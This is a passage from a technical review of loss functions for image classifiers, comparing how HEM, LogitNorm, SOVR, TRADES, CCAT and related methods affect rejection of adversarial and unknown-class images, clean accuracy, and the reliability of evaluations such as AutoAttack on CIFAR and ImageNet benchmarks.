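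Suppose a network correctly labels 940 of 1,000 clean pictures. The threshold must accept 893 of those 940. After an attack, the network correctly labels only 10 of the 1,000 pictures. The system accepts 8 of those 10 and rejects 50 of the other 990. DAR is (8 + 50)/1,000, or 5.8%.

When an attack succeeds on nearly every picture, as here, DAR is close to the share of pictures rejected. If the attacked pictures had the same confidence scores as correctly labelled clean ones, the system would reject 5% of them. A DAR of 5% therefore shows no ability to recognise an attack, just as an AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

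*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty for rejecting a picture that stays the same or falls as the alteration gets larger. Rejecting an almost unaltered picture can therefore carry a higher penalty than rejecting a heavily altered one. DAR, by contrast, ignores the size of the alteration.

### HEM against the other losses

Spratling and Schütt tested the same 15 combinations of dataset and network that they used for unknown classes. With the MSP as the score, HEM consistently outperformed cross-entropy, by a margin they describe as large. It also had the highest average DAR of all the losses they tested, including LogitNorm and MM.

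When Spratling and Schütt trained on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, HEM again beat cross-entropy. LogitNorm did worse than HEM on adversarial images but about as well on the other measures. The abstract of their revised paper still lists adversarial robustness among the tasks on which HEM beats cross-entropy, but not among those on which it beats every other loss.

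Only two of these results are given as numbers, and the rest are plotted. The WRN-22-10 network trained with HEM on CIFAR-10 had a DAR of 5.91%, and halving the initial learning rate raised it to 6.34%. Both are barely above the 5% reference level. For comparison, Spratling's ResNet-18 reached 68.55% on CIFAR-10 after training on adversarial images.

### Ordinary errors inside the score

Even the 5% level may be too lenient a standard, because DAR on attacked pictures includes those the network mislabels without any attack. AutoAttack normally leaves these pictures unaltered. Networks tend to be less confident about them, so the system rejects many of them, and each rejection counts as correct even though the picture was not altered.

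The size of this effect can be calculated from Spratling's results for standard ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10, the networks classified 94.46% of clean pictures correctly. The threshold accepted 95% of these, or 89.74% of the test set. DAR on clean pictures was 93.20%, so the other 3.46 percentage points must come from pictures that the networks mislabelled and the system rejected. The table compares this calculated share with Spratling's reported DAR for attacked pictures.

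| Dataset, score and share of correct clean pictures accepted | Clean pictures mislabelled and rejected | DAR on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP, 95% | 3.46% | 3.57% |
| CIFAR-10, MLS, 95% | 2.76% | 2.88% |
| CIFAR-10, energy score, 95% | 2.60% | 2.73% |
| CIFAR-10, MSP, 99% | 1.14% | 1.18% |
| CIFAR-100, MSP, 95% | 8.86% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-100, MLS, 95% | 7.17% | 7.59% |
| CIFAR-100, energy score, 95% | 6.50% | 6.96% |
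| CIFAR-100, MSP, 99% | 2.74% | 2.90% |

In every row, ordinary errors account for nearly all of the DAR. On CIFAR-10 with the MSP, only about 0.1 points come from pictures that the attack actually altered, so the system accepted about 99.9% of the successful attacks. Rejecting 5% of pictures at random would have worked better. On CIFAR-100, DAR is more than twice as high, mainly because the network makes four times as many ordinary errors.

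The same correction lowers HEM's 5.91%. The HEM network mislabelled 5.27% of clean pictures. If the system rejected about 62% of these errors, as it did with Spratling's standard network, those errors would account for 3.3 of the 5.91 points. The remaining 2.6 points would mean that it rejected about 3% of the successful attacks. This estimate is rough because the two networks differ in design, but it suggests that HEM does better than cross-entropy while still accepting almost every successful attack.

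Clean accuracy can also distort comparisons between losses, since a less accurate network has more ordinary errors to reject. HEM's accuracy is about 1 point below cross-entropy's on average, which could add at most 1 point to its DAR, although HEM might also reject a larger share of its errors. The distortion may be greater for DICE loss, which comes from image segmentation and is unrelated to the confidence score of the same name. On the unequal training sets, DICE loss was much worse than HEM on every other measure, but better at handling attacked pictures when the score was the MLS. Researchers could remove this distortion by reporting rejection only for pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

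### Which datasets raise the average?

Spratling and Schütt plot averages on a scale from 10% to 35%, well above HEM's 5.91% on CIFAR-10, so other combinations must have scored much higher. Ordinary errors explain part of the difference, because TinyImageNet and ImageNet-1K are harder to classify than CIFAR-10, and networks trained on them have more errors to reject. The HEM paper lists an accuracy of 67.25% on TinyImageNet, which leaves about 33% of pictures misclassified. If the system rejected 38% of these, as it did for the standard CIFAR-100 network, they would add about 12 points to DAR.

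But errors can't explain the highest results, because the scale for individual networks extends to 80%. MNIST is the most likely source of those results. Its digits are on a plain background, so an attack that adds grey speckles makes them look quite unlike the training pictures, and networks may still classify some of the attacked digits correctly.

A few high results would raise the average considerably. If the three MNIST networks had a DAR of 60% and the other twelve had 8%, the average would be about 18%. A reader could easily think all the networks had moderate protection, when those trained on photographs had almost none. The average is therefore a poor guide for anyone who wants to classify photographs.

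### An attack that aims only for a wrong label

AutoAttack is designed to make the network choose a wrong label. To get past a system that rejects uncertain images, an attacker also needs the network to be confident in that label. These aims can conflict, as in the following logits, where the first class is correct.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | MSP | Outcome with a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
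| −2, 3, 3, 0 | 5.72 | 0.49 | rejected |
| 0, 5, 0, 0 | 5.02 | 0.98 | accepted with a wrong label |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy would produce the first set of logits rather than the second, because the first gives the correct class a lower probability. But two wrong classes are tied in the first set, so the MSP is low and the system rejects the image. An attacker who knew the rejection rule would choose the second set.

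An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defence, including its rejection rule. Against the MSP, the attacker could choose one wrong class i and change the picture to minimise −log pᵢ, which raises the probability of that class. With CIFAR-10, the attacker would repeat this for all nine wrong classes and keep the picture with the highest MSP. Against the MLS, the attacker would raise the wrong class's logit instead.

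Spratling and Schütt tested HEM and LogitNorm only with AutoAttack. An adaptive attacker can always use AutoAttack's image if that image gets past the threshold, so their results are an upper limit on how well the losses would do against such an attacker. The limit is already close to 5% for HEM on CIFAR-10, so a stronger attack could lower the score only slightly. Testing with a stronger attack matters more for the datasets with higher scores, and for deciding whether HEM's advantage over cross-entropy is real.

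That advantage could be partly a side effect of AutoAttack being designed to produce a wrong label rather than a confident one. Cross-entropy produces large logits, so an attack that pushes an image past the decision boundary often gives one wrong class a much higher logit than the others. HEM and LogitNorm tend to produce smaller gaps, so the same attack may leave the wrong label with only moderate confidence. An attack designed to produce high confidence might remove much of the difference.

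Lower confidence gives no protection by itself, because the threshold falls along with the confidence of clean pictures.

Gains from RegMixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures as well as ordinary ones, can also be fragile. In Spratling's tests, it raised DAR for attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from 3.57% to 14.77% with the MSP, although the network labelled none of them correctly. Ordinary errors account for only 3.3 points of that. But DAR was 4.19% with the MLS, and 1.92% with the stricter MSP threshold that accepts 99% of correctly labelled clean pictures. On CIFAR-100, the gain with the MSP was less than 1 point. Moderate success against AutoAttack with one score and one dataset is therefore weak evidence of success in other settings.

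Researchers rarely test confidence scores for unknown classes against such attacks. In a 2024 study, Lorenz and colleagues evaluated 16 post-hoc detectors, which are scores that work on an already trained network, against several attacks. They note that most studies of these detectors neglect adversarial images, and they propose a testing programme whose last stage uses adaptive attacks. Spratling suggests also testing with images of unknown classes that an attacker has altered to make them harder to reject. HEM and LogitNorm do well on unaltered images of unknown classes, but those results don't show how they would do on that test.

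### How a loss can mislead an attack

Changing the loss can also make a network look robust by spoiling the gradients that an attack follows, which is called gradient masking. The network still misclassifies slightly altered images, but a weak attack fails to find them.

Cross-entropy can cause the problem when logits are large, because its slope shrinks as the correct logit's lead grows. With ten classes and a lead of 20, the slope is about −0.00000002, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Some attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so they can work with a small slope, but not if rounding distorts the sign.

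Yu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point*, notes that PGD with cross-entropy significantly overestimates robustness and that researchers attribute such failures to gradient masking. The DLR loss reduces the problem because it divides by a gap between logits and so doesn't depend on their overall size.

An attack that maximises the training loss itself would be unreliable against networks trained with margin losses. The gradient of HEM is zero once an image satisfies the margin, so PGD would have no direction in which to change the image. AutoAttack avoids this problem because it uses its own losses on the network's logits.

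LogitNorm's short logit vectors should even make cross-entropy attacks easier. At their average length on CIFAR-10, the top probability can't exceed 0.35, so the gradient for the correct logit has a size of at least 0.65, which is too large for rounding to matter. AutoAttack is therefore unlikely to miss many mistakes because of gradient masking in networks trained with HEM or LogitNorm. This fits Spratling and Schütt's remark that accuracy on attacked images was low for every loss. The doubt about their results is more about what the attack aims to do than whether it can cause errors.

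### Earlier losses that seemed robust

In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) tested mean squared error as an alternative to cross-entropy, and replaced one-hot labels with random codewords. They wanted to study other losses because published attacks usually targeted networks trained to minimise cross-entropy and output softmax probabilities. This is also a reason for caution, since an attack built for one kind of network may work badly on another that is no more robust.

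Kannan and colleagues proposed logit squeezing in 2018 to keep the network from becoming too confident. It adds a penalty on the length of the logit vector to the cross-entropy loss and trains on images with random noise. A similar penalty made rejection of unknown classes worse in the LogitNorm experiments.

Max-Mahalanobis center loss, from Pang and colleagues (2020), drops the softmax during training. It fixes one centre for each class before training and spreads these centres as far apart as possible. For a picture with features h and correct class y, the loss is half the squared distance from the features to the centre μ_y:

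L = ½‖h − μ_y‖²

The network then predicts the class with the nearest centre. Pulling each class into a tight group was supposed to leave more room between classes and make it harder for small changes to move an image from one class to another.

Logit squeezing and Max-Mahalanobis center loss both seemed to give substantial robustness without adversarial training, but both proved much less robust under stronger attacks. In 2018, Mosbach and colleagues showed that logit squeezing distorts the loss in ways that misdirect gradient attacks, and that longer attacks from many random starting points succeed far more often. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences, including Max-Mahalanobis center loss, and greatly reduced the robustness of models trained with it.

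Weighted forms of cross-entropy had similar trouble, even in adversarial training. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that these losses left models vulnerable to AutoAttack because the correct class's logit was not far enough above the others.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, sets entry rules to limit misleading results. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a defence must generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when it classifies, and contain no optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks, so that researchers don't simply design defences to beat AutoAttack.

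Even a defence that follows the rules can look more robust under AutoAttack than it is. One leading network on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 72.08% under AutoAttack, but only 68.94% under an attack that uses smooth approximations in place of steps that lack useful gradients. The drop is modest because the network is already robust. Accuracy would fall far more for a network that owed most of its apparent robustness to masking.

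### A margin in logits is not a distance in pixels

Since HEM requires the correct class to lead by a margin, it might seem that a small alteration could not change the answer. But the margin is measured between logits, while an attacker changes pixels. What matters is how far the picture is from the nearest decision boundary, measured in pixel changes. For a rival class i, this distance is approximately

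R ≈ (z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇ₓ(z_y − zᵢ)‖

The denominator is the length of the gradient with respect to the pixels, which measures how quickly the lead can shrink as the picture changes. If the lead is 2 and the gradient has length 10, a total change of about 0.2 is enough to reach the boundary, which is less than half the 0.5 limit in the AutoAttack tests. Doubling all the logits doubles both the lead and the gradient's length, so the distance stays the same.

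HEM constrains only the numerator, so a network can satisfy the margin on every training picture by responding very strongly to small details, which attackers can then easily exploit.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a loss by Elsayed and colleagues that targets the pixel distance directly. The loss is zero if R is at least a chosen minimum γ, and γ − R otherwise. For a misclassified picture, R is negative, so the loss exceeds γ. Because R already contains a gradient, training needs gradients of gradients, which takes more computation than HEM. The loss can also use the distance in a hidden layer, but a large distance between features doesn't guarantee a large distance between pictures either.

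### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Tramèr argued that noticing that something is wrong with a picture is closer in difficulty to finding its correct label than it might seem. He proved that a system that reliably detects alterations up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that labels images correctly under alterations up to ε/2, without the option to reject any.

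Suppose the detecting system works for a clean picture x. It accepts x with the right label, and for every altered version within distance ε of x, it either gives the right label or rejects. An attacker now changes x by at most ε/2, which gives a picture x̂. The new classifier handles it as follows:

1. It searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts. At least one exists, because x is within that distance.
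2. It outputs the label of the accepted picture it found, x′.

Since x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, x′ is within ε of x. The system accepts no picture within ε of x under a wrong label, so the label must be right.

For CIFAR-10, a system that reliably detected alterations of 8/255 would therefore imply a classifier that resisted alterations of 4/255. The new classifier needs no further training data, so anyone who claims strong detection is also making a strong claim about how much a network can learn from the existing data. Tramèr used this to check published detectors. For most of those he examined, the claimed detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which casts doubt on the claims.

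The argument has three limits. First, the resulting classifier has to search so many images that nobody can run it as described. A practical detector might therefore still be easier to build than a practical robust classifier. Second, the guarantee for the classifier covers only half the original distance. Third, the proof assumes that the detector works against every alteration within ε, so it does not apply to a detector that stops only AutoAttack.

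HEM's 5.91% is too little detection to conflict with the proof. The proof is more relevant to the hope that a better loss could raise the figure to, say, 90% against adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. Such a loss would also solve much of the problem of robust classification, at least in principle, without any training on adversarial images.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang (2022) relates a similar argument that a robust rejection rule may face the same limit on accuracy as a robust classifier, perhaps because of too little data or poor generalisation. Pang also describes an ideal score, the softmax probability of the true class rather than the top class. When the MSP is above 0.5, this "true confidence" is above 0.5 if the predicted label is right and below 0.5 if it is wrong, so it separates the two cases perfectly. For an attacked picture of a cat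 with probabilities of 0.98 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat", the MSP is 0.98, but the true confidence is 0.01. A system in use doesn't know the true class, so it would have to estimate the true confidence from the altered picture, which involves much of the difficulty of classifying it.

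## What does the choice of loss change when the network is trained on adversarial images?

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its training pictures, protects against attacks far better than changing the loss in ordinary training does. Within adversarial training, one alternative to cross-entropy raises accuracy on attacked pictures by about 0.5 to 3 percentage points. Losses that train a network to reject attacked pictures have had mixed results, and some early gains shrank under stronger attacks.

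### One loss, two jobs

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σₙ max L(xₙ + δₙ, yₙ; θ), with each maximum over ‖δₙ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the weights, δₙ is the change to image n, ‖δₙ‖ is the largest change to any colour value, and ε is the limit on that change.

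Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent. Kanai and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. The program then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images and repeats the process for the next batch. Each update therefore needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

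When a network is trained on adversarial images, the loss guides the search for each altered image and determines what the network learns from it. These two steps can use different losses.

HEM and LogitNorm would be poor choices for the first job because their slopes can fall to zero. HEM's slope is zero once an image satisfies the margin. With a temperature of 0.04 and 32-bit arithmetic, LogitNorm's slope is zero once the correct logit's lead exceeds about 68% of the logit vector's length, because the top probability then rounds to exactly 1.

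### TRADES: a weight between clean and robust accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors on attacked pictures into two groups. Some pictures have the wrong label even without an attack. Others have the right label but lie so close to a decision boundary that an attack can change it. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each group:

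L(f(x), y) + β max D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture x. The second compares the network's output for x with its output for the altered picture x′, and the maximum is taken over all alterations within the limit. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The paper writes β as 1/λ.

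Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 on the altered one. The cross-entropy term is 0.105 and the divergence term is 0.226, so the total loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. The divergence term doesn't use the label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled pictures.

The table shows the effect of β on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

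| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 improves the score on adversarial images by 18 points and lowers the score on clean images by 4. Raising it further to 5 adds only 6 points on adversarial images and lowers the clean score by another 5.

### Why extra weight on hard pictures backfired

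Some images remain easy to attack even after adversarial training. Kanai and colleagues measured the margin between the correct class's logit and the largest incorrect logit on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. With cross-entropy, the images formed two groups, one with large margins and one with margins close to zero.

An obvious remedy is to give the second group more weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes such a method, known as GAIRAT. It argues that even large networks may lack the capacity to fit every attacked picture, so training should concentrate on pictures near a decision boundary. GAIRAT counts how many attack steps, κ, it takes to change a picture's label, and sets the weight to

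w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

where K is the total number of steps and λ is an adjustable constant, unrelated to the one in TRADES. With λ = 0 and K = 10, a picture that fails immediately has a weight of almost 1, one that fails after five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has 0.00005. The program then rescales the weights to a fixed total, so extra weight on hard pictures means less weight on easy ones.

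When each network faces the stronger of two attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures, GAIRAT is about 3 points less accurate than ordinary adversarial training. Under the first attack, GAIRAT's accuracy was 53.76%, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then changed the attack by multiplying the logits by 10 before the softmax. This lowered GAIRAT's accuracy to 43.89%, but it weakened the attack on the ordinary network, whose accuracy rose to 52.61%.

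Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's apparent robustness to gradient masking. A small example suggests how closely spaced logits can cause this. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 0.3, its closest rival 0.2 and the other eight classes 0. The cross-entropy attack pushes up all nine wrong logits, but only 13% of that push goes to the closest rival. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this share to 48%, so the attack works mainly on the one class that can overtake the correct one.

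Kanai and colleagues found that under GAIRAT and similar methods, the pictures formed a single group with leads close to zero. The extra weight had not increased the leads of the hard pictures, and the leads of the easy pictures had shrunk.

### The one-vs-rest loss

Kanai and colleagues instead give the hard pictures a different loss. The one-vs-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

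L = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ log(1 + exp(zᵢ)), summed over the wrong classes

The one-vs-rest loss is small only if the correct logit is well above zero and every wrong logit is well below zero. For a cat photograph with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog", and 0 and −1 for the other two classes, the loss is 4.06, compared with 0.135 for softmax cross-entropy. Most of the 4.06 comes from the "dog" logit, which is positive even though "dog" is wrong. The slope of the loss with respect to that logit is 0.95, about eight times as steep as under softmax cross-entropy.

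To compare the two losses mathematically, Kanai and colleagues consider a single picture whose logits all start at zero and can move freely. If w is the weight on the picture's loss and there are K classes, the correct logit's lead after a long training time t is approximately

- log(Kwt) with cross-entropy
- 2 log(wt) with the one-vs-rest loss

The ratio of the two leads approaches 2 as training continues, whatever the weights. Reweighting does so little for hard pictures because, according to the formulas, multiplying a picture's weight by ten adds only log 10, or about 2.3, to its lead under cross-entropy.

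The difference arises because cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between logits, so its slope shrinks as the gap grows. The one-vs-rest loss raises the correct logit and lowers each wrong logit separately, so each slope depends on a single logit. If the correct logit is 3 and the other nine are −3, the gap is 6 but each logit is only 3 away from zero, so the gap grows about four times as fast as under cross-entropy.

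The ratio approaches 2 slowly. With ten classes and a weight of 1, the leads at t = 1,000 are 9.2 and 13.8, a ratio of 1.5. Kanai and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.87 at the end of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

Kanai and colleagues also compared each picture's lead with the sensitivity of its logits, estimated from gradients, because a lead between logits is not a distance in pixels. On CIFAR-10, fewer pictures had leads that were too small for their sensitivity with this method than with cross-entropy.

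### Switching losses within a batch

The full method, called SOVR, works as follows:

1. Attack every picture in the batch using cross-entropy.
2. Rank the attacked pictures by the lead of the correct logit.
3. Apply the one-vs-rest loss, multiplied by a constant, to the pictures with the smallest leads.
4. Apply cross-entropy to the rest.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, step 3 covers 40% of the batch and the constant is 0.4. Accuracy on adversarial images was highest at 40%. Applying the one-vs-rest loss to every image produced larger leads on the training images but also more overfitting.

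The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, averaged over three training runs. MAIL is another reweighting method, which uses softmax probabilities to measure closeness to the boundary. The last column combines SOVR with TRADES.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | GAIRAT | MAIL | SOVR | TRADES | SOVR with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 37.7% | 39.6% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 49.8% |
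| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.9% | 41.8% | 43.3% | 53.1% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 37.6% | 41.2% | 48.5% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7% | 19.8% | 16.7% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 24.6% |

SOVR beats cross-entropy in every row, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, while the two reweighting methods lose 4 to 10 points. Tuning may account for part of SOVR's advantage, because Kanai and colleagues chose its two settings separately for each dataset and network, and cross-entropy has no such settings.

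Extra training data helps more than the new loss does. With a million generated images and a slightly different wide network, cross-entropy reached 59.3% on CIFAR-10, about 7 points above its result in the table. Using SOVR as well raised this to 60.9%.

### What adversarial training does to rejection

Adversarial training also makes successful attacks easier to reject. Spratling's adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a detection accuracy rate (DAR) of 68.55% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. It labelled 54.1% of them correctly, so at least 14.5 points of the DAR must come from rejecting images it labelled wrongly. Ordinary errors account for about 5.8 of those points. The other 8.7 imply that the system rejected more than a quarter of the successful attacks, whereas the standard network accepted almost all of them.

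However, the networks became much worse at rejecting unknown pictures. The table gives DAR on CIFAR-10. For unknown pictures, DAR is the share rejected. The last two rows show large networks that ranked highly on RobustBench in November 2024. One was trained on adversarial images with a limit on the change to each colour value, and the other on adversarial images with a limit on the total change.

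| Network | Attacked pictures | Unknown classes | Noise, blobs and scrambled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 3.57% | 74.61% | 62.62% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 68.55% | 49.76% | 13.31% |
| RobustBench network, limit per colour value | 86.43% | 60.10% | 22.42% |
| RobustBench network, limit on total change | 82.80% | 73.49% | 48.53% |

An attacker who can't fool these networks by altering a picture could therefore fool most of them with meaningless images. One exception is an adversarially trained Swin-L network on ImageNet-1K, which rejected 95.71% of meaningless images but only 45.60% of images from unknown classes.

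Accuracy without rejection has improved more slowly. Pang noted in 2022 that the best networks hardly exceeded 67% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The leading RobustBench network described earlier is only slightly better, at 69% to 72% depending on the attack.

### Training the network to be unsure

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give a confident, correct answer for every adversarial image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this behaviour doesn't extend sensibly to alterations larger than those used in training. Their method, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as the alteration grows, so that the system can reject the image.

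Half of each batch stays clean. For the other half, the program looks for the alteration that gives some wrong class the highest probability. It then applies cross-entropy with a target that mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = s × (one-hot label) + (1 − s)/K, with s = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)¹⁰

With ten classes, the target for the correct class falls quickly:

| Size of alteration, as a share of the limit | 0 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
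|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability for the correct class | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT with attacks that aimed for high confidence in a wrong class. They set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly labelled clean pictures, then measured the share of wrong labels among the accepted pictures, where lower is better. All three CIFAR-10 networks in the table were trained only on the first kind of attack.

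| Attack limit | Adversarial training | TRADES | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per colour value | 62.7% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| 0.06 per colour value | 93.7% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| 2 in total change | 98.4% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| 10 altered pixels | 74.4% | 36.9% | 23.0% |

CCAT is the best of the three against the last two attacks, which differ in kind from those used in training, but the worst against the familiar attack. The TRADES network was about ten times as large, which may explain some of its advantage.

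CCAT is also unusually hard to test properly, because an evaluation with one attack can make it look much safer than it is. On house numbers, the most successful single run of an attack produced an error of 23.6%. When Stutz and colleagues took the most damaging result for each picture from 84 runs, the error rose to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, doing the same raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%.

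### Coupling two confidence scores

Pang's rectified rejection tries to estimate the true confidence, the ideal score described earlier. A small extra network reads the features and outputs a number A between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

R = MSP × A

During adversarial training, an added loss pulls R towards the true confidence. The ideal A is the probability of the correct class divided by the MSP, which equals 1 when the predicted label is right. For the attacked cat in the earlier example, it is 0.01/0.98, or about 0.01.

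Pang proves that the two scores together can separate right labels from wrong ones. If A is always within ξ/2 of its ideal value, and the system first rejects every picture with an MSP of 1/(2 − ξ) or less, then R is above 0.5 for every remaining right label and below 0.5 for every remaining wrong one. For example, if ξ = 0.4, the MSP threshold is 0.625. For a right label, A is at least 0.8, so R exceeds 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. For a wrong label with MSP c, the correct class has a probability of at most 1 − c, and the error in A adds at most 0.2c to R. R is therefore at most 1 − c + 0.2c, which is below 0.5 when c is above 0.625.

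The assumption about A is the weakness, because an attacker can alter the picture to mislead the extra network too, and nobody can check the size of that network's error without knowing the true label. Pang estimates that only about half of attacked pictures benefit from the guarantee.

In most experiments, Pang used R alone as the score. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures that were accepted, with the threshold set to accept 95% of correctly labelled ones. Both attacks targeted only the label. The multi-target attack is stronger because it tries different wrong classes in turn.

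| Training and score | Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | Multi-target attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rectified | 58.21% | 56.18% |
| TRADES, MSP | 57.62% | 53.69% |
| TRADES, rectified | 58.52% | 54.83% |
| CCAT, MSP | 51.68% | 34.21% |
| CCAT, rectified | 53.89% | 36.48% |
| ATRO | 36.04% | 32.53% |

Rectification adds only 1 or 2 points. Ordinary adversarial training with the MSP reached 57.30% under the first attack, so the gain there is also about 1 point. In a similar test, knowing the true confidence would have raised accuracy to almost 89%, so the extra network achieves little of the theoretically possible gain. CCAT loses 17 points under the multi-target attack, which again shows that its results depend heavily on the attack.

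Pang also reports 84.32% for rectified rejection under AutoAttack, but this figure isn't comparable with those in the table. AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails, so the images the network classifies correctly in that test are clean and easier to distinguish from altered ones. This may also inflate Spratling's DAR results for adversarially trained networks.

### A hinge loss with a price for rejecting

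ATRO, the last method in the table, builds the choice to reject into a margin loss. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, train a classifier f and a separate rejection function r, and the system rejects a picture when r is zero or negative. They develop the method for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and use the loss

L = max(1 + (α/2)(r − yf), c(1 − βr), 0)

where α and β are positive constants and c, between 0 and 0.5, is the price of rejecting a picture. The first term penalises accepting a picture without a sufficiently strong correct answer. The second penalises rejection. Training minimises the largest value that this loss takes within the attack limit, so the attack targets both functions.

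With α = β = 1 and c = 0.2, the loss for a wrong answer with yf = −4 is 4 if r is 2, but only 1.4 if r is −6. For a right answer with yf = 4, the loss is zero if r is 2. Minimizing the loss therefore encourages the network to accept strong right answers and firmly reject wrong ones.

The hinge loss may not be the only reason for the method's poor results in Pang's comparison. Kato and colleagues note that extending the method to more than two classes requires extra rules of thumb, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

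### Where HEM and LogitNorm would fit

Spratling and Schütt trained their HEM and LogitNorm networks on ordinary images, so their results don't show how either loss would perform in adversarial training. Adversarial training could use either one to update the weights, and cross-entropy or another loss to generate the adversarial images.

HEM might fail in the same way as reweighting. With HEM, the network doesn't learn from pictures that already satisfy the margin, so easy pictures might keep only small leads, as they did under GAIRAT. But the network would start learning from such a picture again as soon as an attack pushed its lead below the margin, whereas GAIRAT gives a picture little weight until an attack can change its predicted label within a few steps.

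A fair test would train the same network separately with cross-entropy, SOVR, HEM and LogitNorm, using the same attack during training. It would then test each version against two attacks, one designed to cause any wrong label and one designed to cause a confident wrong label. It should also include unknown classes and meaningless images, because adversarial training can make a network worse at rejecting both.

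## What does better rejection cost in clean accuracy?

The losses that reject unknown classes better than cross-entropy usually lower clean accuracy by about one percentage point or less. HEM is about one point less accurate than cross-entropy on average, and LogitNorm is up to 1.4 points less accurate. Whether better rejection justifies the lower accuracy depends on how many unknown pictures the system receives and how serious each kind of mistake is.

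### HEM and the learning rate

Spratling and Schütt found that training with cross-entropy gave clean accuracy about one percentage point higher than training with HEM, on average across their 15 combinations of dataset and network. A one-point loss matters more for an accurate network. A fall from 95% to 94% increases the number of errors by a fifth, while a fall from 70% to 69% increases it by only about 3%.

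Part of the gap may come from the training settings, which Spratling and Schütt chose for cross-entropy. With those settings, the WRN-22-10 network trained with HEM labelled 94.73% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Halving the initial learning rate raised this to 95.32%, which removed about one in nine of its errors.

Cross-entropy didn't get the same chance, so the test shows that HEM could do better, but not that the gap would close.

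HEM might benefit more than cross-entropy from a lower learning rate, because a few unsolved pictures can still cause large updates late in training. A fair comparison would require choosing the learning rate separately for each loss, as Genç and colleagues did.

### LogitNorm and ELogitNorm

In the original LogitNorm experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.06 points. Ding and colleagues found a larger drop. They compared ResNet-18 networks after a short training run of 100 epochs (90 for ImageNet-200) and a long run of 200. The table gives clean accuracy.

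| Training set and run | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 95.06% | 94.30% | 94.47% |
| CIFAR-10, long | 95.10% | 94.83% | 95.11% |
| CIFAR-100, short | 77.25% | 76.34% | 76.67% |
| CIFAR-100, long | 77.47% | 76.06% | 77.37% |
| ImageNet-200, short | 86.37% | 86.04% | 86.39% |
| ImageNet-200, long | 86.58% | 86.41% | 87.12% |

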